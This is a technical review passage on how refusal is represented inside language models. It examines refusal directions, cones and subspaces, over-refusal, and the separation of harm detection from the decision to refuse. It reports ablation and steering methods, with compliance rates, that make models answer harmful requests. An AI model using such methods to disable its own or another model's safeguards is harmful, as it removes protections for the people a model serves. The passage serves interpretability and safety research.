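On this account, the size of the largest working cone depends on how far a harmful prompt's signal exceeds the threshold, and a smaller margin allows a larger cone. If the threshold is a fraction t of the signal, all N basis vectors work under ablation only if N is less than 1/(1 − t). A t of 0.6 allows two dimensions, and a t of 0.85 allows six. Larger Qwen models might therefore have larger cones because their harmful prompts exceed the threshold by less, or because they have more unused dimensions into which a basis vector can point without side effects. Neither explanation would mean that they use more dimensions to decide whether to refuse.

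The experiment with several attempts per prompt does not clearly separate the two accounts, because its baseline was repeated responses under one trained direction, which may not be the best in the cone. If the model reads a single direction, the cone member closest to it should work best for every prompt, and choosing a different member for each prompt should not help. Comparing against the cone's best member, applied to all prompts, would have tested this more directly.

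Other work has also found multiple directions for other behaviours and in model weights. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations for five traits other than refusal. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the traits measured with each vector differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The most extreme pair, for sentiment in Llama, points in largely opposite directions, but the measured sentiment differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could be because neither vector changed sentiment much, so the pair is weak evidence that both vectors work.

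*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to rank neurons by their contribution to refusal. The top 1% from each method overlapped by only 3 to 6% across four models, compared with 0.5% for a random selection, but editing either set could make a model refuse. The paper attributes this to a redundant subspace and cites the cone results as predicting it. But many sets of neurons could also write to one direction, so the small overlap doesn't show whether refusal uses a subspace or a single direction.

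### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular refusal directions act as separate mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves r · x unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute with the altered activation, so they may write less along r. The team trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, then measured each direction's cosine with the last token's activation on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction reduced the other's cosine in later layers.

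They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Write x for an ordinary activation and x_v for the activation at the same layer when v is ablated throughout the model. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

cos(x, r) = cos(x_v, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x_r, v)

To find such directions, the team added a fourth term to the loss, the average over layers of

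(cos(x, r) − cos(x_v, r))² + (cos(x, v) − cos(x_r, v))²

They gave this term a weight of 200 and applied it only to the first 90% of layers, because enforcing it close to the output constrained the model's text too much. They then searched for directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and of every direction already found. Results varied widely between runs, so they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that best suppressed refusal on validation prompts.

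Several such directions exist. Ablating any of them produced more compliance than ablating a random vector, though directions found later in the search had weaker effects. Even the first gave a compliance rate of only roughly 36%, compared with 53 to 80% for the difference in means, depending on the model. Ablating the independent directions together was more effective. On Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose with each additional direction and passed that of the difference in means once the team ablated four, after which the gains diminished. Ablating several differences in means taken from different layers brought no such improvement. The team concluded that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

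Independence alone does not establish this. If we add a third coordinate of 100 to the earlier example, to represent everything else the activation contains, ablating (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the activation's cosine with (0.71, −0.71, 0) only from 0.0704 to 0.0705, so the two directions pass as independent. But if later layers only turn the first coordinate into a refusal, ablating either direction works by lowering that coordinate. Their effects also add up, because ablating both removes it completely.

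The joint ablation is harder to reconcile with a single dimension given the other results. Ablating the difference in means, v, changes an activation x's component along another direction r by (r · v)(v · x). If r is independent of v, this change must be small, so r must be nearly perpendicular to v wherever v is strongly expressed. The shares of one signal that perpendicular directions remove cannot add up to more than 100%. So if four independent directions together remove more than the difference in means does, the difference in means must account for less than half the signal. A direction trained directly for its effect could remove nearly all of the signal, and should therefore do clearly better than the difference in means. Yet on Gemma 2 2B, the trained direction produced 79.9% compliance, only slightly more than the 78.6% from the difference in means.

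Refusal could still use a single dimension, because the calculation assumes that harmful prompts share no other content along the ablated directions. If they do share other content there, ablating r removes (r · x)(r · w) from the signal, which can be much larger than the share calculated from the angle alone. The comparison also comes from one small model. Still, it is the paper's only experiment in which a subspace outperforms single directions, and so its best evidence that refusal uses more than one dimension.

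Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that optimising every direction for the same target texts may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and they suggest using more varied targets or a reward from a judge model instead. They also note that other regions may control refusal. The number of mechanisms could therefore be higher than their search indicates. Because the targets came from the difference in means, training favoured directions that reproduce that direction's particular effect on the model's text, and a direction that stopped refusals in some other way would have scored worse. If the trained directions turn out to act through the same later computation, the training procedure may be part of the reason.

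### Whether different methods find the same subspace

If refusal occupies a definite subspace, different methods should find the same one. Winninger (2025), in *Research note*, compared the difference in means with the direction used by a linear probe for harmful prompts in Llama 3.2 1B. The two directions were close in early layers but diverged in later ones, with a cosine as low as 0.39. Probes trained from different random starting points also had different directions. Winninger took the disagreement between methods as evidence against a single refusal direction.

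Neither observation requires more than one dimension. A probe is trained to tell two groups apart, so it gives little weight to any direction in which both groups vary widely. For two normally distributed groups with the same covariance Σ and a difference in means d, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹d. Suppose the groups differ by 1 along an axis with variance 1 and by 2 along an axis with variance 100. The difference in means then points along (1, 2) and the probe along (1, 0.02), so the cosine between them is about 0.47. This value doesn't depend on how the later layers use either axis.

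The disagreement between probes trained from different starting points has a simpler explanation. Gradient descent changes a probe only along combinations of its training activations. If there are fewer training prompts than dimensions, part of the random starting vector is perpendicular to every training activation and never changes unless training penalises large weights. Two probes can therefore classify every training prompt identically and still point in different directions.

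*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a model that declines questions it cannot answer, which is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests. The probe and the difference in means had a cosine of 0.46, well above the 0.02 expected by chance in 2,048 dimensions. They differed partly because the difference in means also picked up the topics of the questions and how recent their subjects were. A third direction, optimised for its effect, was at 50 degrees to the plane spanned by the probe and one latent of a sparse autoencoder. The probe, the latent and the optimised direction were therefore related, but the optimised direction was not a combination of the other two.

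The 2025 note proposed a way to find whole subspaces that takes less compute than cone training. Winninger grouped about 1,270 harmful prompts by topic, computed a difference in means for each group and kept the directions that were least aligned with one another. The note applied this method to Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Ablating one direction did not stop refusals in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, but ablating several reduced them.

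Winninger's 2026 paper, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, replaces the clusters with an average gradient outer product. The method fits a smooth function f that predicts from an activation whether the prompt was harmful. At each activation xᵢ, the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The method then averages over all n activations:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

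The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the prediction changes most. *xRFM* (2025) describes M as an estimate of the covariance of the gradients, without subtracting their mean, and the procedure as a kind of supervised PCA. After computing M, the method uses it to measure distances between activations, refits f and repeats, typically about six times. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) had applied the same procedure to language models and recommended it when the relevant subspace has more than one dimension.

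In principle, we could use M to determine how many directions f depends on, which we cannot determine from a cone. If f depends on a single direction w, so that f(x) = h(w · x), every gradient is a multiple of w, and M has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, not five. More generally, *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) considers functions that depend on x only through its projection onto an r-dimensional subspace. Except in degenerate cases, the eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly that subspace.

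However, the guarantee concerns the function f, which here predicts the prompt's label, and the later layers may ignore information that helps to identify harmful prompts. It is also hard to estimate M from limited data. Zhu and colleagues prove recovery for inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1, given somewhat more than dᵖ examples, where d is the number of dimensions and p is the degree of a polynomial part of f that already involves every relevant direction. The linear part has the same gradient everywhere and can reveal only one direction, so finding two or more requires p to be at least 2. With 5,000 dimensions, the guarantee then needs over 25 million examples, and Winninger had around a thousand. Fewer examples may be enough for real activations, which vary mainly in far fewer dimensions than they have entries, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

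The starting matrix also limits which directions the method can find. Winninger builds it from the direction of a linear probe and the ten leading principal components of the activations (the directions in which the activations vary most). The gradients of f always lie within the span of the current matrix, so every direction the method finds is in the original span, which has at most eleven dimensions.

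Even so, ablating these directions had a large effect. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* compares the methods by the percentage of harmful requests with which a model complied. The arrows run from one ablated direction to five:

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Cone training | Topic clusters | Gradient outer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67 → 72 | 62 → 74 | 77 → 96 |
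| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76 → 79 | 75 → 79 | 73 → 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 → 56 | 45 → 91 | 52 → 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23 → 34 | 2 → 37 | 20 → 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | not tested | 0 → 12 | 6 → 19 |

On Qwen 3 8B, the best single direction reached 23% and the best five-dimensional subspace 73%, with no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This gap is much larger than any in the cone experiments, and it supports the case for several dimensions. The evidence from the 14-billion-parameter model is weaker. Five directions still left it refusing most requests, and its MMLU score fell for reasons Winninger could not explain.

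Cheng and colleagues made Qwen 3 8B comply with most harmful requests by subtracting a single vector. That seems to conflict with the 7% for ablating one, but subtraction and ablation can have different effects, as they did in the toy model with weapons and fraud requests. A single readout could also explain the difference, since subtraction can push a signal past zero while ablating a poorly aligned direction leaves part of it in place. The experiments also differed in their prompts and judges, and Winninger compressed the models' weights to four bits, so the comparison is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

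Winninger's control of ablating random directions was also a weak test, because ablating a random direction removes hardly any of an activation. The directions from the gradient method are among the directions along which activations vary most. Ablating leading principal components unrelated to refusal would show whether the extra compliance depends on refusal at all.

Steering gives some reason to doubt the paper's description of these eigenvectors as a refusal cone. On harmless prompts in Qwen 3 8B, adding the first eigenvector induced refusal, as expected. Adding the second did so for some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth had no effect. Ablating the later eigenvectors without the first was also much less effective. Most of the directions lack the first property that Wollschläger and colleagues required, that adding more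 of a direction makes refusal more likely. They might carry information that helps the model recognise harmful requests, which would make ablating them effective even if adding them did not trigger refusal.

The comparison with cone training is also inexact, because Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one sampled direction at a time, whereas Winninger's version of the method removes the whole basis at once and trains it with the chain of thought switched off. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* leaves open what its subspace represents and how it relates to those found by other methods. Measuring the angles between the subspaces would show how far they overlap geometrically. To find out whether they play the same role in refusal, one could ablate one subspace and then test whether also ablating the other reduces refusals further.

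## Different kinds of refusal: separate directions with a shared effect

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A model may decline because it handles only text and can't transcribe a recording, because the user left out information it needs, or because the question assumes it had a childhood. Models also turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous, an error called over-refusal. Most of the experiments described so far used harmful requests, so the directions and cones they found may cover only one kind of refusal. If other kinds depend on other directions, some of the extra dimensions researchers find may reflect different reasons for refusing.

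### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts from four public collections. Six sets concern safety or content rules, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do or be, two contain requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and the last is labelled over-refusal. For each set, the team computed a difference in means in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

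The last set's label is misleading. Its prompts come from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar wording, and the paper's appendix lists the unsafe requests as the ones to be refused. The resulting direction therefore separates harmful requests from harmless lookalikes and does not isolate mistaken refusals.

The team says the cosines between the directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6. In their full matrix for Gemma, the 55 pairs average 0.55 and range from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The directions form two groups, one for safety and content rules and one for requests that are impossible or unclear. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from fresh samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them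 either, since every set draws on many topics.

A cosine of 0.5 is harder to interpret than it looks. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. Let a and b be the averages of two unrelated categories and c the average of the harmless pool, and suppose that the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Then

(a − c) · (b − c) = |c|², |a − c|² = |b − c|² = 2|c|²

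and the cosine between the two directions is 0.5. Two categories with nothing in common can therefore produce a typical value from the matrix. The cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 among five of the safety and content sets are better evidence of a common component. All of these figures describe only where activations lie.

### Steering along each direction

The team next added each direction to the activations while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the strength used for the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Most directions had a similar effect on Llama and Qwen. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates near 50%. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single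 shared control, with which refusing more harmful prompts also means refusing more harmless ones.

Weaker steering reveals differences between the vectors that disappear once a model refuses nearly everything. At a strength of 30, the safety and content directions made Gemma refuse 56 to 82% of the harmless prompts, while the four directions for impossible or unclear requests made it refuse only 38 to 40%. At 60, those four reached 47 to 71%. A single effective dimension would explain this if the four directions had a smaller component along it and so needed stronger steering. But Gemma refused at least 89% of the harmful prompts at every strength in this series, which left little room for the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones to differ between directions.

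The results for Llama suggest that the directions are not fully interchangeable. At a strength of 1, all 11 directions led the model to refuse 30% to 34% of harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts rose to between 56% and 60% with the safety and content directions, but only to between 46% and 55% with the other four. These rates are more reliable as comparisons between directions than as absolute values, because the test set does not seem to match its description. The unsteered Llama should have refused half of each group, but the table lists 44% and 26%.

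The directions also differ in the refusals they produce. A language model classified the reasons that steered models gave in response to 25 prompts per direction. When Gemma was steered with the direction from requests that treat the model as human, all its refusals cited its own limits. For example, when asked how to steal from an old lady, a model steered this way explained that it wasn't a person and couldn't act in the real world. The direction from incomplete requests made Gemma call the request unclear in 76% of cases. The effect was weaker in the other models, where the first direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds (48% for Llama and 64% for Qwen).

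In a further test on Gemma, the team took the 32 prompts used to compute a safety direction, rewrote them as requests on the same topics but beyond the model's abilities, and computed a new direction from them. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Five other kinds of rewriting changed the number of refusals in the intended style by at most 7.

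A score that records only whether the model refused would be the same for two steering vectors even if one made the model apologise for lacking a body and the other made it warn about the law. Steering may therefore have one effective dimension for the decision to refuse and others for the wording of the refusal.

### Ablating directions on a mixed pool

Ablation gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all 11 categories, kept those that a model normally refused, and counted how many it stopped refusing after they ablated one direction throughout the network. Most single-category directions had little effect. The last row of their summary table lists much higher figures for a direction built from prompts drawn evenly from all 11 categories: 87.1% for Qwen, 69.5% for Llama and 81.1% for Gemma.

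The detailed tables in the appendix assign those three figures to other directions. The 87.1% belongs to a direction computed from a curated set of prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety collection. The figures for Llama and Gemma come from the best of five random draws under a different recipe, which selected short questions that the model refused crisply. The evenly mixed direction did much worse:

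| Direction ablated | Refusals ended in Qwen 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single category, median of 11 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Single category, best of 11 | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| Curated WildGuardMix prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Even mix of categories, mean of five draws | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions with crisp refusals, mean of five draws | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
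| Short questions with crisp refusals, best draw | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The caption for the Llama column describes the test prompts as ones that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama might have answered some of them without any ablation. The 91.8% for Qwen is for the XSTest direction, but the summary table gives 73.5% for that direction.

The corrected figures weaken the argument that mixing categories recovers a core common to all refusals. They also weaken the opposite argument, that refusal must have many directions because single-category directions fail. Two directions computed from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, ended 12.5% and 87.1% of Qwen's refusals, so a poor result can come from the choice of prompts rather than the number of dimensions. Every success also used a single direction, so these experiments contain no case in which a subspace succeeds where the best single direction fails.

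The main text and the summary table seem to conflict on one point because they report different tests. According to the text, ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates refusals of safety and content prompts. For this test, the team used a separate set of 47 harmful prompts per category and counted the refusals that remained after ablation. In Gemma, 0 to 15% remained for the safety, content and XSTest sets and 34 to 45% for the other four. For the table, they counted the refusals that ended in the mixed pool, and the safety direction from WildGuardMix ended only 1.8% of them in Gemma.

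The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two tests probably used different directions. The appendix doesn't identify the prompts used to produce the direction in the first test. The curated direction is the most likely candidate, since it ended 95.7% of Gemma's safety and content refusals in the mixed pool. The match is imperfect, because it ended only 25% of the other refusals. The first test is informative mainly about Gemma, since the team chose the prompts based on what Gemma had refused and reused them for the other two models.

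In both tests on Gemma, refusals of impossible or unclear requests were harder to remove. Ablating the best direction in the mixed pool ended 96.9% of safety and content refusals but only 40.6% of the others. Directions computed from these other refusals worked even less well. Ablating the one from incomplete requests ended none of them, and the other three ended at most 4.7%. Either these refusals need several dimensions or the difference in means is a poor way to find the one they use. The team didn't ablate all 11 directions together, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

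### A shared core of latents

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. They then steered the model with the average direction of the top ten latents. This usually raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, as before, while random latents had much weaker effects.

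They then compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category in three layers of Gemma. They report that 878 to 893 latents appear in all 11 lists, which they interpret as a shared core, and that a longer tail of latents belongs to only one or a few categories. The core must be smaller than they report, because latents common to all 11 lists cannot outnumber those common to any two, and their pairwise comparisons include two categories that share only 787, 767 and 731 latents in the three layers.

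Roughly three quarters of each list could still be shared, but 1,000 latents is a long list for comparing kinds of refusal, since few latents are active on any one token. If fewer than 1,000 distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, latents unrelated to refusal fill the rest of each list, and these may be the same in every list. Most categories also share their harmless prompts, which makes the lists more alike. The steering experiment, which used ten latents per category, is better evidence for a common effect than the overlap.

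The specialised latents seem to correspond more to types of request than to styles of refusal. GPT-4 labelled them using the prompts that activated them most, with labels such as anonymous threats, stock tips and audio transcription. It gave even the shared latents different labels on different prompts. Latent 550 was labelled as harmful public messages in the combined data and as unsupported media in the set about the model's abilities. A latent that is active on both kinds of request might represent a shared reason to refuse, or the labels might only reflect the prompts that GPT-4 saw.

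### Refusing on instruction or for lack of knowledge

A developer can make a model refuse harmless questions by telling it to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues, whose safety results supported a single direction, also studied this kind of refusal. They built 200 pairs, each containing a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless question, and computed subspaces from the activations at the end of the response. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control in either model. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation was ineffective in all four test settings. In Qwen2.5-3B, it affected refusals, but with three or five dimensions it also made the answers less coherent.

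The paper infers that refusal in general contexts has a richer geometry than refusal for safety. The Llama result suggests another explanation. One of the four settings consisted of plain harmful requests, for which the team had already shown that ablating one direction from the safety pairs was enough. The new subspaces failed even there, so the problem may be which directions they contain rather than how many. Activations at the end of a finished refusal may represent the fact that the preceding text is a refusal, whereas the decision to refuse comes before that text is written.

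A second result from the same experiments is more convincing. Ablating the safety subspace suppressed refusals of harmful requests but had little effect when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. Since the ablated directions were the same and only the reason for refusing changed, this is causal evidence that the two kinds of refusal depend on partly different activations. It doesn't show how many dimensions refusal on instruction takes. That kind of refusal may not involve a special mechanism at all, since a model can follow an instruction to refuse in the same way that it follows an instruction to answer in French.

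Some refusals happen because the model doesn't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared a probe, an SAE latent and an optimised direction, and tested each by steering. In Qwen3-1.7B, the three directions lie 50 to 81 degrees apart. Adding any of them turned most confident wrong answers into responses that began like refusals, but only about a third of these became real refusals. The rest returned to answering the question. In a control, forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without changing its activations, also led to real refusals about a third of the time.

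Those directions may therefore share little more than their effect on the first few words of a response. Models open their refusals in only a few ways, whatever the reason for refusing, so vectors that act on quite different internal features can look alike if the experimenter scores only the opening. Steering in the opposite direction mostly turned refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact, so the directions seem to control whether the model attempts an answer, not the knowledge stored in it.

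### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Refusal of harmful requests may combine separate parts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed marker tokens between the request and the model's reply. Removing these markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, and lowered the rates of the other two models by 15 to 17 percentage points. The researchers suspected that the models detect harm by the end of the request and form the decision to refuse at the markers.

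They tested this on cases in which harmfulness and refusal come apart, namely harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared each activation h with the average of refused harmful requests, μ₁, and the average of accepted harmless ones, μ₂:

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

A positive s places the request in the first cluster. At the last word of the request, the exceptional cases mostly fell into the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the last marker, they fell into the cluster that matched the model's decision, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. This grouping of activations doesn't establish that the model uses the groups.

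To test causation, the team added a question to the prompt, such as whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer no for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction, computed at the last word of the request, tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction, computed at the last marker, left it at no. For ordinary requests without the added question, adding either direction made refusal more likely.

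This is difficult to explain with a single dimension, because two vectors that only raised the same number should have pushed the answer the same way. The refusal direction may favour words of denial, which would fit the idea that it lies closer to the model's output than to its judgement of the request. But the two directions come from different tokens, so the test is better evidence for two stages of a computation than for a two-dimensional subspace within one activation. In the same study, harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, which would make sense if several judgements of harm led to a common decision.

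Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the parts in another way. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and compared its activations before and after. For each layer, they fitted a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

x_after ≈ W x_before + b

The singular value decomposition of W − I (with I the identity matrix) gives perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the change in activations depends on them. The team measured dimension by counting the components needed to reach a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example refusals, the count was 1 in each of the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20. The count reflects only variation that training introduced, so it omits features the model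 already had. It also omits any shift that is the same for every prompt, because b absorbs that shift.

The largest component predicted refusal well in later layers. So did some smaller components, even though they were nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction. To interpret the components, Pan and colleagues traced each one back to the words that contributed most to it. In one example, the jailbreak was a request for a fictional study of divisive ideologies. The second component in layer 14 responded to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", the fifth to parts of the name ChatGPT, and the sixth to words from a scripted cheerful opening.

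The team then estimated how much each component contributed to the largest component in layer 25. The largest component in layer 14 scored 0.517, the fifth and sixth scored 0.094 and 0.086, and the one for fictional framing scored −0.108, so it counted against refusal. These scores are attributions for a single handmade prompt rather than results of interventions. The team also linked the sixth component to recognition of PAIR, an automated jailbreak, and removed it while the model was generating text. In another intervention, deleting trigger words from harmful prompts made the fine-tuned model refuse less often. The results suggest a dominant refusal direction, with several smaller features that raise or lower its activation.

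### Over-refusal

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that mistaken refusals of harmless requests do not use the same direction as correct refusals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas, and collected the cases in which it refused. Explaining 80% of the variance in the model's activations took more principal components for these over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests.

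That count reflects variance in the activations, which may have little to do with refusal. The activations clustered by task, and the over-refusals lay within those clusters. A mixture of translation and sentiment analysis prompts will spread over more dimensions than a more uniform set, whether or not the model refuses them. A second measurement removes some of this variation by computing one over-refusal direction per task and measuring how much of the whole set a single direction can capture. On Llama, the best direction captured 46.9% for over-refusal and 79.7% for harmful requests. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B (74.6% against 78.9%) and Gemma-3-4B (67.3% against 73.5%).

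Maskey and colleagues also ablated the direction for harmful requests in Llama. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%, and over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%. They emphasise that the intervention reduced correct refusals more, but it also removed over half of the over-refusals, so the two kinds must share something. A method that adapts the intervention to the task eliminated over-refusals, and the model still refused 30% of harmful requests. These are single runs on small samples. The success of task-specific interventions is also compatible with one direction per task, so it doesn't show that over-refusal within any one task has several dimensions.

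How similar the two kinds of refusal appear depends heavily on the prompts. In an appendix, Joad and colleagues computed one direction from refused harmless prompts and another from refused harmful prompts, in each case subtracting the average activation of answered harmless prompts from the average for the refused ones. The two directions had a cosine of only about 0.1, though each was fairly stable across samples. Maskey's team found cosines of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B, but their harmless tasks often contained harmful text, so both of the team's directions probably reflected some harmful content.

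Joad's team concluded that the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts does not yield a generic refusal direction. Their comparison of refused and accepted harmful prompts supports this conclusion, because it produced a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the usual one. The result also supports the suggestion by Arditi's team that the refusal direction might partly represent harm.

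### Several features or one feature with several dimensions

Suppose that a model has a separate direction for each reason to refuse, such as harmful content or a missing attachment. Let v₁ to vₖ be these directions and f₁ to fₖ the strength of each reason in a given prompt. Later layers could add the reasons up along one direction w and refuse when the total exceeds a threshold:

w · x = f₁ (w · v₁) + … + fₖ (w · vₖ) > θ

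The reasons for refusing then span k dimensions, but the decision depends on only one direction, w. Steering far enough along any vᵢ with a positive component along w causes a refusal, as Joad's team observed. The wording can still differ, because the layers that choose the words may also respond to other parts of vᵢ. A vᵢ with a negative component along w makes refusal less likely, as fictional framing does in the work by Pan and colleagues. Ablating w stops every kind of refusal.

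Alternatively, the later layers might respond to each reason for refusing separately and produce a refusal if any one is strong enough. The toy model with requests about weapons and fraud works this way. Stopping every refusal then requires ablating a subspace, even though each feature in the model is one-dimensional.

A single feature with several dimensions would be different from both. Engels and colleagues require that such a feature not split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Reasons for refusing seem likely to split this way, because fictional framing can accompany harmful or harmless content, and few requests both contain hate speech and refer to a missing attachment. A subspace containing all these reasons would then count as a collection of simpler features, however many dimensions an experimenter had to ablate.

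Some of the ablation results support the view that the directions represent different reasons for refusing. Joad's team also tested Qwen 1.8B on prompts it normally refused. Ablating the direction derived from questions with no determinate answer ended 51% of refusals of impossible or unclear requests, but only 15% of safety and content refusals. Ablating the XSTest direction ended 52% and 90%, respectively. If the two directions differed only in overall strength, their effects should have been similar on the second group as well as the first.

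Even this selectivity doesn't rule out a single direction for the final decision, because how much of the signal an ablation removes depends on the content of the prompt as well as on the angle between the directions. Ablating a vector that mainly represents unanswerable questions will remove more of the signal from those questions than from requests for weapons, even if both signals end up in w. To test whether they do, one could train a single direction whose ablation stops all kinds of refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for harmful requests, and compare it with ablating the category directions together. If ablating them together stopped clearly more refusals with equally coherent output, the decision itself would probably use more than one dimension.

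## How training sets the number of dimensions refusal occupies

A single direction controls refusal surprisingly well, even though harmful requests have little in common on the surface. Nothing in a transformer's design forces a request for malware and a request for a racist joke to produce the same internal signal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes the shared direction to the training text. Example refusals tend to open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Teaching a model to produce the same first word after many different requests may push its activations in the same direction each time.

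### From a repeated first word to a repeated push

In supervised fine-tuning, training raises the probability of each successive token of an example refusal. Labunets considers only the first token, r. Let w_k be the vector for token k in the unembedding, and p_k the probability that the model currently gives that token. The loss is −log p_r, and its gradient with respect to the last layer's activation is

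g = −w_r + (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Moving against the gradient reduces the loss, so the activation should move towards w_r and away from the average vector of the tokens the model expected. If every example refusal starts with the same token, the same w_r appears in every gradient.

Training changes activations only indirectly, by adjusting the weights. For a small step of size η, the activation changes by about −ηJJᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and J is the matrix of the activation's derivatives with respect to the weights. Because of the factor JJᵀ, this change can point in a different direction from −g. Labunets therefore measured the changes directly, by taking one tiny training step on each example, recording how the activation moved, and then restoring the weights.

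To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix and computes its stable rank from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …:

sr = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and k if they are spread equally over k perpendicular directions.

A lemma gives the stable rank of the first tokens themselves. Represent each of N refusals by a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 elsewhere. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are perpendicular, and the column for a token that opens c refusals has squared length c. These squared lengths are the squared singular values, and they add up to N. The stable rank is therefore

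N / (count of the most common first token) = 1 / (its share of all refusals)

If 54 of 60 refusals open alike, the stable rank is 60/54, or 1.11. If four openings are equally common, it is 4. The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so if 30 of the 60 begin with "I" and the other 30 each begin with a different word, it is 2, the same as for two equally common openings.

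The gradients can be less spread out than the tokens because they also depend on the model's current predictions. Suppose the vectors w_k are perpendicular and of length one, and the model is certain to begin with "Sure". Every push then has a part towards one of the refusal words and a part away from "Sure", and the second part is the same in every push. With m equally common refusal openings, the stable rank of the pushes is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1.6 for four openings and stays below 2 for any number.

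Labunets observed a similar limit in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a chat model with one billion parameters and 16 layers. Pairing the same 80 harmful requests with up to 16 different openings raised the stable rank of the last layer's gradients, but the increase soon levelled off. At layer 7, where ablation works well, the stable rank was on average 2.27 times its value at the last layer.

A theorem in the paper limits how much stable rank can change between layers, but it assumes that all prompts share one layer-to-layer map. Attention breaks this assumption because its effect depends on the prompt. The limit is also loose. If each map stretches some directions twice as much as others, the theorem allows stable rank to change by a factor of 4 per layer, or about 65,000 over eight layers. The case for the mechanism in the middle layers therefore depends on the measurements.

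### The evidence from OLMo

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Labunets used 60 harmful requests to compute and ablate a difference in means at each stage. The ablation had almost no effect on the base model but reduced refusals in checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning onwards.

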